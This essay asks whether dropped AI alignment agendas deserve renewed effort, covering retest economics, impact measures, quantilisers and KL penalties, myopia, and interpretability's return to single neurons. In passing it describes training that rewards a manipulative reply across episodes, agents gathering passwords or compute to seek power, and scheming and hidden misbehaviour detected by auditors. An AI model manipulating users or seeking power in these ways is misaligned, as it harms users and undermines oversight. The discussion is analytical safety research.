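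The best-known historical example has not held up well. Zollman argued that a 1954 study that found no bacteria in the stomach led researchers to drop the bacterial theory of ulcers too early. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* examines publications from the decade before that study and concludes that researchers had already abandoned the theory. If so, the study's wide circulation did not cause the mistake.

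### Bandit problems and Thompson sampling

Zollman's doctors face what statisticians call a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", a slang name for a slot machine. A gambler can choose among several machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. A gambler who always plays the machine that has paid best so far may never discover a better one, but constantly trying the others wastes money on bad machines.

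Thompson sampling is a simple and efficient way to balance the two. The gambler chooses each machine with a probability equal to the current probability that it is the best. Suppose that an established method succeeds half the time and that a researcher initially considers every success rate for a new method equally likely. The new method then has a 1/2 chance of being better, so the researcher tries it half the time. One failure lowers the chance to 1/4, a second to 1/8 and a third to 1/16. The researcher would then wait 16 rounds on average before trying it a fourth time. If the fourth trial succeeded, the chance would rise to 3/16.

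Three failures in a row do not justify permanently ruling out a method, because a method that works 60 per cent of the time will fail three times running in about 6 per cent of cases. Thompson sampling selects a failing option less and less often but never rules it out completely.

This assumes that the success rates stay the same. Statisticians call the problem a "restless" bandit when the rates can change, and in that case old failures gradually stop being informative. Some exploration should therefore never stop, because nobody will notice that a bad option has improved unless someone keeps checking it.

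In the essay *Timing Technology*, Gwern Branwen argues that people often foresee correctly which technologies will become possible but are wrong by years or decades about when. Visitors to the 1964 World's Fair in New York could see a videophone, and for decades critics cited its failure as proof that nobody wanted one. Then smartphones made video calls ordinary. Virtual reality headsets failed repeatedly because good screens and sensors were too expensive, and research on virtual reality could not fix that. Smartphone makers eventually made the parts cheap for their own reasons. Palmer Luckey, whose company Oculus revived the headsets, said that somebody could have built his design in 2007 for a few thousand dollars but that nobody was paying attention.

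Branwen concludes that people should try a good idea less often after many failures, but never stop for good. An investment firm could keep a list of attractive ideas that have failed and try each again after 2.5 years, then 5, 10 and 20, or whenever the cost of computing falls tenfold.

The examples are mostly technologies that eventually succeeded, so they show that a failed idea can succeed later with better timing, but not how often this happens. Branwen's general point does not depend on them, though. If outside conditions can make an idea workable, a test from 20 years ago is weak evidence of whether it would work now. The point is weaker for ideas, such as perpetual motion machines, that failed for reasons no outside change can remove.

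### How often to test again

A simple model shows what the interval between tests should depend on. Let c be the cost of one test, h the chance each year that a missing enabling condition arrives, and v the cost of each year's delay in noticing that it has arrived. If researchers test every T years, they spend c/T a year on tests. The condition will on average arrive halfway between two tests, so they will notice it T/2 years late, and the expected cost of delay is hvT/2 a year. The total yearly cost is

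c/T + hvT/2

Testing more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest when its rate of change, −c/T² + hv/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2c/(hv))

Suppose a test costs $500,000, the condition has a 2 per cent chance of arriving each year, and each year of delay costs $2 million. Then T = √(1,000,000/40,000) = 5 years. At that interval, tests cost an average of $100,000 a year, and the expected delay costs the same. Testing every year would raise the total from $200,000 to $520,000 a year, most of it spent on tests that find nothing new.

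The numbers are invented and the model is only illustrative. It assumes that a test always detects the condition once it is present, that the yearly chance stays the same, and that the interval is short compared with the average wait, which is 50 years in this example. Its most useful feature is the square root, which limits the effect of errors in the inputs. A funder who overestimated h fourfold would test every two and a half years instead of every five, and one who underestimated it fourfold would test every ten. Either mistake would raise the total only from $200,000 to $250,000 a year. Tests should also be more frequent if they become cheaper. If AI research agents cut the cost of a test to $5,000, the interval would fall to six months.

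v has to allow for the possibility that the idea will not work even when the condition arrives. If the idea has only a 1 per cent chance of working by then, v falls from $2 million to $20,000 and the interval between tests grows from 5 years to 50. The model's assumptions no longer hold at that point, but the result still implies that the funder should hardly ever test.

The formula gives constant intervals, whereas Branwen suggests doubling them. The two can agree if each failure makes the idea look less promising, but the interval doubles only if the product hv falls by three quarters each time. Doubling therefore suits cases where each failure is fairly strong evidence against the idea. If a test fails only because a condition known to be missing is still missing, the next interval should stay about the same.

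Scheduled tests of an idea are often unnecessary because people can see when the condition it depends on is being met. Anyone could follow the price of computing in the 1970s, and doctors knew when flexible endoscopes became available. In such cases, it takes less effort to decide in advance what to watch for and test the idea once that happens. Regular tests are for conditions that people can recognise only by trying the idea.

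### What a small budget buys

The easiest way to keep a small, sustained share of effort on an idea that most of the field has left is to write a good record of why people stopped. It should describe what they tried, which step failed, what they thought was missing and what would make another attempt worthwhile. Researchers can write this in a few weeks while they still remember the details. A later team cannot properly repeat an experiment that nobody described in full, as happened with cold fusion.

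Preserving skills takes more effort, because somebody has to keep doing the work and teaching it. Scientists cannot simply change methods when a funder asks. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, examines the practical difficulty of moving them and stresses the need to plan training and recruitment. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, add that the difficulty varies. A researcher who builds computer models of societies can change topics fairly easily, but one who studies brain scans may need expensive equipment or long retraining. Keeping a small group going makes most sense where restarting would be slow.

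Wu and O'Connor recommend putting most of the money into the most promising theories and reserving smaller pots for less promising ones. Long-term grants can protect laboratories that would otherwise lose their funding. Where experts disagree about which ideas are promising, a funder could reject the clearly bad proposals and choose among the rest by a lottery weighted toward the preferred approaches. A lottery also helps with a problem that Kitcher's model ignores: nobody knows the real ceilings. But a series of unconnected winners may never build up the critical mass that some approaches need.

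### The CIFAR programme

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) made the best-known investment of this kind in 2004, when neural networks were out of fashion. According to CIFAR (2024), Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others successfully proposed a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which Hinton directed until 2013. Brain Canada's *Creating computers that work like the human brain* explains that CIFAR's research programmes connect researchers from different countries and disciplines. CIFAR therefore did not have to build a laboratory or employ a full staff. The programme later had 38 members.

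Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for its budget. The sums people quote range from about C$1 million to about C$10 million a year, so any calculation of its return on investment would be guesswork.

The results were impressive. Hinton's team won the ImageNet competition in 2012, while he was still running the programme. CIFAR also lists a 2013 paper on speech recognition and a 2015 review of deep learning by Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun among the programme's selected publications. *Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'* (Farrow, 2019) reports that the three came together at CIFAR in 2004. They shared the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for their work on deep learning, and Hinton won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

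It is harder to say what would have happened without the programme. Its members had university posts, and the 2012 result also depended on graphics cards and labelled photographs that CIFAR did not pay for. The programme probably contributed most by helping to keep a group of experts in contact, so that they could act quickly once the cards and photographs were available. That could easily have saved a few years. However, the accounts of its importance come largely from CIFAR and its partners, who have an interest in making it seem important.

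Survivorship bias is a problem here too. To learn whether such programmes are usually worthwhile, someone would have to list all the unfashionable work that CIFAR and similar institutes supported around 2004 and see what came of it. One success could still justify many failures if the programmes were as cheap as the lower budget figure suggests.

### Opportunity cost and hopeless work

Every researcher on an unfashionable idea could be working on something more promising. In Kitcher's model, this objection fails for large fields, where the last few people on the favoured idea add very little, but it can still hold for small ones, as in the case of k = 0.02. There are also many dropped ideas, and an argument that seems to justify putting six people on one of them cannot justify putting six on each of fifty. A funder therefore has to compare them with one another as well as with the favoured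 idea. That probably means keeping records on nearly all of them, retesting some, and paying a permanent group to work on very few.

Delay can also harm people outside research. Wu and O'Connor point out that doctors who keep testing a bad treatment hurt their patients, and that companies can exploit disagreement among scientists. The tobacco industry, for example, paid for research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease. These are good reasons not to pursue some ideas, but they hardly apply to a small project that harms nobody and that nobody uses to excuse delaying a decision.

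The researchers also take a risk, since they are less likely to make a discovery that advances their careers. Wu and O'Connor suggest compensating them. Long contracts and help with moving to another field afterwards would both do this.

Another danger is that a small programme will continue long after its idea has become hopeless. The people who know most about it are often the last to recommend closing it. Luckey said that virtual reality researchers did not want to publish a paper saying that the technology was useless for now and that they "should just not have a job for 20 years".

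A funder can reduce this danger by agreeing at the start on what result would count as failure, and by having people outside the programme run the tests. The programme's members should also be able to name a change that could make the idea work, such as a cheaper component or a better instrument. If they cannot, the funder has no reason to wait and should close the programme but keep its records.

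## Dropped alignment agendas and what became of them

Estimating how often dropped alignment agendas return requires a list of them that wasn't selected by how they turned out. An online discussion among alignment researchers provides a small one. One participant asked which alignment ideas people had roughly abandoned, without asking whether they were right to, and suggested six: impact measures, quantilisers, market making, STEM AI, microscope AI and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Another added HCH.

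### The seven agendas

- **Impact measures** penalise an AI agent for changing the world more than its task requires. The designer picks a baseline, usually what would happen if the agent did nothing, and subtracts points for departures from it.
- **Quantilisers** choose at random from the best few per cent of the actions that a trusted source, such as a careful person, might take. An ordinary optimiser picks the single highest-scoring action, which may score well only because the scoring is wrong.
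- **Market making** uses two models. One predicts what a person will end up believing about a question, and the other earns reward for arguments that change the prediction. Once no argument changes it, the prediction should match what the person would believe after hearing all the relevant arguments.
- **STEM AI** would learn only science, mathematics and engineering. It could solve technical problems without knowing enough about people to manipulate them.
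- **Microscope AI** would never act. Researchers would train a model to predict something, study its internal workings, and use what it had learned themselves.
- **CIRL** treats a person and a robot as partners with a shared goal that only the person knows. The robot learns the goal from the person's behaviour, and it has a reason to accept correction because correction is evidence about the goal.
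- **HCH** stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers a hard question by passing parts of it to copies of themselves, and each copy can consult further copies. Supporters hoped that an AI system trained to imitate the whole arrangement would be more capable than the person and just as trustworthy.

| Agenda | Reason given for leaving it | Did anyone dispute that people had left? | Later return |
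|---|---|---|---|
| Impact measures | Doubtful assumptions, better options elsewhere | No | Yes, in 2026 |
| Quantilisers | None | Partly: a common training penalty does something similar | Only by resemblance |
| Market making | Hard to get working | Yes | No |
| STEM AI | None | Partly: one participant expects variations of it to return | No |
| Microscope AI | None | Yes, two participants | Yes, on a small scale |
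| CIRL | Fails too easily if designers misdescribe the problem | No, though one participant still thinks it basically right | Yes, on a small scale |
| HCH | None | Only indirectly | Only by resemblance |

Nobody gave a reason for dropping four of the seven agendas, so it is hard for a funder to judge whether to revive them. Some reasons are easy to guess. General models trained on human writing turned out to be good at science, so there was little demand for a STEM AI with narrower knowledge. Ought, the organisation that tested the ideas behind HCH on human volunteers, switched to building a research assistant.

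The defender of market making said it was no more abandoned than debate or amplification, two other methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot check unaided. All of them are hard to get working. The same defence covers HCH, the ideal that amplification approximates. But the person who listed market making admitted that it had appeared in only one post. It never had a community of researchers to abandon it, so it fails test (a).

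### Three small revivals

Alex Turner developed one of the best-known impact measures and later asked other researchers why they doubted the approach. Turner's post, *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, quotes a grant-maker who had recommended funding the work largely because trusted colleagues were excited about it. Without their enthusiasm, the grant-maker would have worried about diverting attention from more promising research and about "somewhat dubious philosophical assumptions".

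Turner's measure, attainable utility preservation, checks how an action would change the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals:

score(a) = R(a) − λ × average of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

R(a) is the task reward for action a, and Qᵢ(a) is how well the agent could pursue goal i after taking that action. An agent that breaks a machine can do less afterwards, and one that takes over a factory can do more, so the penalty discourages both. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. The agent may do damage if λ is too low and does nothing if it is too high.

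*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) revives this measure in a more general form. Designers can replace Q with any scoring function, and the system adjusts λ as it runs, which gives a formal guarantee about how often it breaks the limit. The paper is too recent for the method to have become widely used. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) uses a similar baseline to judge how badly an agent has performed, rather than to limit what the agent changes, as impact measures do.

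Microscope AI has had a modest success. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, which had taught itself the game, and taught them to four grandmasters, who then did better on test positions. One participant in the discussion thought that AI companies would turn to microscope AI once their next model looked dangerous and nobody knew how to control it. Another pointed out that AI models now write code and formal proofs, and took this to show that people want knowledge in symbolic form. That is weaker support, because a proof written by a model is output, which microscope AI was meant to avoid relying on.

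CIRL continues under the name "assistance games". In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant that helps people build structures in the video game Minecraft without being told what they are building. There were far more possible goals than earlier methods could handle, although misunderstanding what someone wants does little harm in a game.

### Quantilisers and the KL penalty

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. Many add a "KL penalty", which penalises the model for moving away from the one they started with. One participant called the penalty a more elegant version of quantilisation, and said the field had adopted it by accident because outputs became incoherent without it.

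A quantiliser that samples from the top 1 per cent of a trusted source's actions can take any given action at most 100 times as often as the source would. If the source has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the quantiliser's chance is at most one in 10,000, however bad the scoring is. This guarantee doesn't require anyone to know in advance which actions are catastrophic. The same limit makes quantilisers less useful. If only one in a billion of the source's actions solves a problem, the quantiliser has to sample from such a small top fraction that the guarantee is worthless.

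The KL penalty also starts from a distribution that people consider fairly safe and limits how far optimisation can move from it. In both cases, a badly designed reward does less harm than it would under unlimited optimisation. But the penalty depends on an average:

KL = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a)/γ(a))

Here γ(a) is the original model's probability of producing output a, and π(a) is the trained model's. The quantiliser in the example has a KL of ln 100, or about 4.6. A trained model with the same KL could cause the one-in-a-million catastrophe 38 per cent of the time, if the reward mistakenly favoured it strongly enough. The catastrophe would contribute 0.38 × ln(0.38/0.000001), or about 4.9, to the KL, and everything else 0.62 × ln 0.62, or about −0.3. The penalty therefore lacks the limit on every single action that made quantilisers attractive for safety.

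Developers can also weaken the penalty by training in several stages and measuring the distance from the previous stage each time, which lets small movements add up. Even with true quantilisers, three stages that each allow a hundredfold increase would together allow a millionfold increase. Some developers have dropped the penalty, as ByteDance did in DAPO, its 2025 recipe for training reasoning models.

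When Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on human preferences in 2019, they penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They said that the penalty kept the model in the range where the learned reward was valid. That is close to the reasoning behind quantilisers, but the technique came from earlier reinforcement learning and owed little or nothing to research on quantilisers. The penalty's success supports the idea that limited optimisation works better than unlimited optimisation.

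### Short episodes and myopia

The same participant thought that myopia, which was not on the list, had returned by accident. Myopia is the proposal to build AI systems that care only about the immediate future, so that they have no motive to gain influence for later. Developers often train a chatbot on one reply at a time, so the episode ends once it has answered and received its reward. They do this mainly because in a long episode it is hard to tell which action earned the reward.

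The comparison holds for what training rewards. Suppose a manipulative reply earns a model 0.2 fewer points now but makes the user rate the next reply 0.5 points higher. If each episode covers only one reply, training discourages the manipulation because the later gain doesn't count. If an episode covers both replies, the model gains 0.3 points overall and training encourages the manipulation.

The resemblance is much weaker for AI agents, which developers train on tasks with many steps. An agent that obtains extra passwords or computing power early in a long task may benefit from them before the episode ends. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the most important factor is the extent to which training environments are long enough to reward acquiring resources and seeking power. The participant who drew the comparison also doubted that companies still end episodes after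 one reply.

Short episodes also do not guarantee a short-sighted model. They determine which behaviour gets reinforced, but a model could learn long-term aims from human writing and still behave well in every episode. Raters can reward long-term effects too, for example by preferring replies that will keep a user coming back.

### Why researchers stopped studying single neurons

Most interpretability researchers had moved away from interpreting individual neurons by 2023, though nobody in the discussion listed it as a dropped agenda. It has since made the best-documented return of any alignment agenda. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, March 2020) proposed to understand neural networks by working out what single neurons detect and how they connect. It mainly studied InceptionV1, a network that recognises images.

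Some neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* separates this observation, called polysemanticity, from superposition, one possible explanation of it. A layer with 1,000 neurons has only 1,000 exactly perpendicular directions but far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network could use the extra directions to store more concepts than it has neurons, though the concepts would interfere with each other somewhat. Each neuron would then help represent many concepts, so studying it alone would reveal little.

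Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. Anthropic (2023) studied a small language model and concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. In the same year, an OpenAI project started by Nick Cammarata found that only about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

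Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts a layer's activity, x, into a longer list of numbers, f, and then tries to rebuild x from that list. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + c × Σ|fᵢ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt version and c is a constant. The first term rewards accuracy. The second pushes most of the numbers in f to zero, in the hope that each remaining one stands for a single concept.

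Autoencoders often reconstructed the model's activity poorly. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders at a single layer usually made a language model predict text as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The list of concepts therefore left out much of what the model knew. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, replied that autoencoders could still be useful.

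### The return to neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoders, and used this to trace which neurons cause particular behaviour.

In October 2026, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, raised a broader challenge in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had misread its early evidence, including evidence from *Zoom In*. *Zoom In* had shown a car detector whose signal seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as superposition predicts. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers the car signal from that combination, and knows of no second published example.

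Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to between 99 and 100 per cent. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. In the smaller ones, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car rather than to cars and something unrelated.

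Cammarata audited neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and the audit treated these two "poles" separately. Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures of concepts had grown out of one concept. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

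Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran more systematic tests on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few specialised groups of neurons. They tested three properties:

- **Sparsity.** They switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in these groups each time the model ran. Its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent.
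- **Number of roles.** Most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the rest.
- **Predictability.** AI research agents wrote a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, another model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, compared with random text. Simulating strong activations from descriptions repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching neurons off.

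The 95 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a random passage is usually about something else. The simulation is a harder test, and 73 per cent is a good result, but the test leaves out weak activations. Tigges and colleagues agree that some neurons are polysemantic. They and Cammarata work for a company that sells interpretability tools, so results from elsewhere are particularly useful.

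*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text about a password-cracking program and on text about the Bible, which looks like a random mixture. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, as in the program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John.

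Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent related concepts. The 1 per cent figure measures something different from Cammarata's 2 to 4 per cent. The "John" neuron easily passes Shone and Dunlap's test, but someone who looked only at its inputs would say it has two functions.

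### What researchers still disagree about

Researchers disagree partly because they define "monosemantic" differently. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria they use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning, including whether it fires on similar inputs, whether a short description fits it, and whether it plays one causal role. A neuron can meet one criterion and fail another, so the low scores of 2023 and the high scores of 2026 do not measure exactly the same thing.

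Other disagreements are about evidence. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9 per cent rise in prediction error that Tigges and colleagues had reported. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each word or part of a word rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The Goodfire model also looked less sparse when the count included a group of neurons that is always active. Its researchers had kept about 8 per cent of the neurons in the specialised groups, but about 18 per cent of all active neurons.

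inneratom-ai has not yet tested the claim that most neurons have one job, and these results do not contradict it. They show that explaining a large model's prediction may involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each is easy to understand.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Each layer of a language model reads from and adds to a shared set of numbers, the residual stream, which carries information for all the other layers. Linsefors expects the model to compress concepts in the residual stream, where space is limited, but not in the neurons, where interference would create too much noise. If so, superposition is real, but researchers looked for it in the wrong part of the model.

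Older evidence also counts against single neurons as units of explanation. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, combinations of neurons gave fuller and clearer explanations than single neurons. Cammarata's account could explain this, since AlexNet lacks many later design improvements, but nobody seems to have retrained it to check. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that it is also unclear how well any of these results apply to the leading companies' private models.

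In practice, neurons are useful but not clearly better than the alternatives. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used neurons to detect harmful text, and they did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped auditors find behaviour that someone had hidden in a model.

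There is a moderate case that researchers abandoned the study of neurons prematurely. A few continued, but most left while the question was still open. Leaving was reasonable given the 2023 scores. But the field had drawn a large conclusion about image models from very few examples, and someone could probably have retrained InceptionV1 with a better design several years earlier. Continued work on language models might have achieved less, because Tigges and colleagues relied on AI research agents to describe neurons, and the agents available in 2023 were not good enough.

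It is too early to call the approach vindicated, because most of the supporting work is only weeks old. Its original purpose has also lost support. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team once aimed mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, the team has turned to work that could help safety immediately or within 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning. Researchers may therefore have found good parts to work with just as one of the main teams put less effort into breaking models into parts.

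### Counting the returns

None of the seven agendas has been vindicated, so none has returned by a strict standard. Four have returned by a looser standard that also counts renewed research and widely used techniques that do roughly what the agenda proposed. Impact measures, microscope AI and CIRL qualify because research on them has resumed, and quantilisers qualify because the widely used KL penalty does roughly what they were meant to do. HCH is a borderline case. Many AI products now split a task among several models, as HCH proposed, but those models do not imitate a careful person, which was the part of HCH meant to provide safety.

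With so few cases, the raw shares of 0 and 57 per cent are misleading. Zero returns out of seven does not mean that dropped agendas never return. A general form of Laplace's rule for predicting the next sunrise gives a more cautious estimate. If k of n agendas have returned, the probability that the next one will is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

| Standard | Returns | Estimate | Plausible range for the true rate |
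|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 of 7 | 1/9, or 11% | 0.3% to 37% |
| Loose | 4 of 7 | 5/9, or 56% | 24% to 84% |

Each range has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true rate, if every rate was equally likely beforehand. In the strict case, the probability that the true rate is above r is (1 − r)⁸, which falls to 2.5 per cent at r = 0.37. With ten times as many agendas and the same share of returns, the loose range would narrow to about 45 to 68 per cent.

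The strict estimate depends heavily on the assumption of equal probabilities. With no cases observed, the formula gives 1/2, which is far too optimistic for most dropped ideas. A starting rate of about 1 in 20, given as much weight as 20 observed cases, would produce an estimate of 1/27, or just under 4 per cent. The strict count is also early, because researchers proposed the oldest of these agendas around 2015, and neural networks took 17 years to recover after *Perceptrons*.

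A larger problem is that the participants made the list from memory. They could not include agendas that everyone has forgotten, few of which are likely to have returned, and this makes the share of returns look too high. They were also unlikely to think of agendas that had already come back, which has the opposite effect. Work on neurons may be one such omission, but adding it now would be a mistake, since it comes to mind only because it returned. Counting it as a strict success would raise the estimate from 11 to 20 per cent (2/10).

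A better count would start from a dated survey of the field, just as a count of older theories should start from old handbooks. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* could serve as the starting list, but it uses only public information, so it would omit agendas that companies pursued and dropped in private. By its own account, it also mostly covers work that is clear enough to write a paper about.

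## How far the historical cases carry over to alignment

Neural networks and continental drift are tempting arguments for returning to dropped alignment agendas. Written out, the argument has five steps:

1. Scientists have abandoned some ideas too early.
2. Alignment researchers abandon agendas for similar reasons.
3. So some dropped agendas would probably work if people returned to them.
4. They would work soon enough to matter.
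5. Funders can find them without spending more than they are worth.

If all five hold, funders should keep some effort on dropped agendas.

### Whether alignment researchers make the same mistake

The safest claim is that scientists sometimes abandon good ideas too early. American geologists' neglect of continental drift is a fair example, though we cannot tell from famous cases how common this mistake is.

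The strongest argument that alignment researchers do the same is in John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. She learns why the problem is hard, makes no progress and leaves. Bob works on debate, gets some small results, and stays because funders keep paying him. Wentworth argues that most of the field ends up on easy problems because results are easier to see than how much a line of work would reduce the danger from AI.

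Wentworth assumes that most of the field works this way, and he admits that the easy problems could be the right ones. One reviewer of the essay replied that much of what it condemns is "correct prioritization by tractability". That is often true, and Widrow's group was sensible to leave multilayer networks after years of failure. But if funders reward quick results, they will drop slow agendas whether or not those agendas are sound, so an agenda's disappearance is then only weak evidence against it.

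The historical cases alone do not show that some dropped agendas would work. There are many such agendas, though, so one might work even if each has a low chance. If each of the seven agendas on the researchers' list had the cautious 1-in-27 chance estimated earlier, and the chances were independent, there would be a 23 per cent chance that at least one would succeed. The chances may not be independent, because several agendas could share a mistaken assumption. Also, the matching coastlines had to have some explanation, but there may be no workable way to align systems much more capable than people.

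The field is too young for its record to settle this. None of the seven agendas has clearly succeeded. But suppose that researchers dropped them all five years ago, that half will eventually succeed, and that success takes 25 years on average. Each agenda would then have about a 9 per cent chance of having succeeded by now, and there would be a 51 per cent chance that none had.

### What a deadline does to a slow idea

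Neural networks took 17 years to recover after *Perceptrons* and 43 to win the ImageNet competition. American geologists accepted continental drift about 40 years after the New York meeting of 1926. Many alignment researchers expect to have far less time. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) cite a forecasting model whose median date for superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people, is mid-2030. Adding their own measurements of AI progress moves the median to late 2028, though they call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast.

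Suppose that an alignment method is useful only if it arrives before superintelligence. If a dormant idea is equally likely to succeed in any year and the average wait is W years, the chance that it succeeds within D years is

1 − e^(−D/W)

| Time left | Average wait of 30 years | Average wait of 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6% | 33% |
| 3.5 years | 11% | 50% |
| 10 years | 28% | 86% |
| 30 years | 63% | over 99% |

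If success in time would be worth $100 million, an idea with an average wait of 30 years is worth $63 million with 30 years left and $11 million with three and a half. If developers also need a year to adopt it, the $11 million falls to $8 million. Nobody could have built the 2012 ImageNet network in 1973, and ideas that depend on a missing condition rarely succeed in the first few years, so even $8 million is probably too high.

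A funder who is unsure of the date and thinks three and a half years and 30 years are equally likely should value the idea at about $37 million. Of that, $32 million comes from the possibility of having 30 years, so the case for funding slow research depends mostly on the chance that the early forecasts are wrong.

A deadline can also make it right to drop an idea that later succeeds. By 1944 the Manhattan Project had given up on Jesse Beams's centrifuges for enriching uranium. Engineers in the Soviet Union greatly improved the design over the following decade, and centrifuges now produce nearly all the world's enriched uranium. The project's leaders still made a reasonable choice, because they needed enriched uranium by 1945.

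### Systems that keep changing

Dropped ideas may be revived much sooner in alignment than in geology. The continents were the same in 1966 as in 1912, but alignment researchers get new systems to study every few months, so an agenda that needs a more capable model may soon have one. AI agents that could describe neurons, for example, made some of the 2026 studies of single neurons possible.

New systems can also remove the reason for an agenda, as general models did for STEM AI, and they make old tests less informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses a report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If so, a negative result from an old model goes out of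 date about twice as fast as it used to. Faster progress also brings the deadline closer, so it does not necessarily give an idea a better chance of being ready in time.

### No magnetic stripes

The stripes on the seafloor persuaded specialists within a few years because only a moving ocean floor could have produced them. Alignment has no comparable test. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research?* explains that researchers cannot release a dangerous model and count the deaths, so they measure proxies, such as signs of scheming. But they have no agreed definition of scheming, and they cannot check whether a proxy score matches what a model would do in situations they cannot test.

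Experienced researchers also disagree about which work is promising. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a group of them compared pairs of proposals for AI safety research, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements that the researchers held strongly, and still estimated human agreement at 77 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The best AI model reached 60 per cent.

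The history of Bayesian statistics shows that a method can win acceptance without a decisive experiment if enough people find that it solves their problems. Some alignment methods could do the same, for instance by catching misbehaviour that an auditor has hidden in a model. But a method's success on today's models is limited evidence that it will work on much more capable ones.

### AI agents as cheap re-testers

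The falling cost of experiments is the best reason to revisit dropped ideas despite the deadline. Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models and 24 human experts eight unpublished problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model or expert chose the experiments, and the same AI coding agent ran them, using up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor.

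Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which refused one of the problems, used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts (plausible range 1.15 to 4.4). A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. If re-tests became cheaper by the same factor of 32, it would be worth running them almost six times as often under the square-root rule. If a deadline cut an idea's value to a sixth, the saving would more than make up for the loss.

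However, these problems came with a quick and reliable score, which alignment usually lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though four tasks are too few to measure the drop precisely. They also classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a newly invented component, but the experts' submissions had none either, so this does not show that the models were less original than the experts. Originality also matters less when re-testing an idea, since somebody has already had it.

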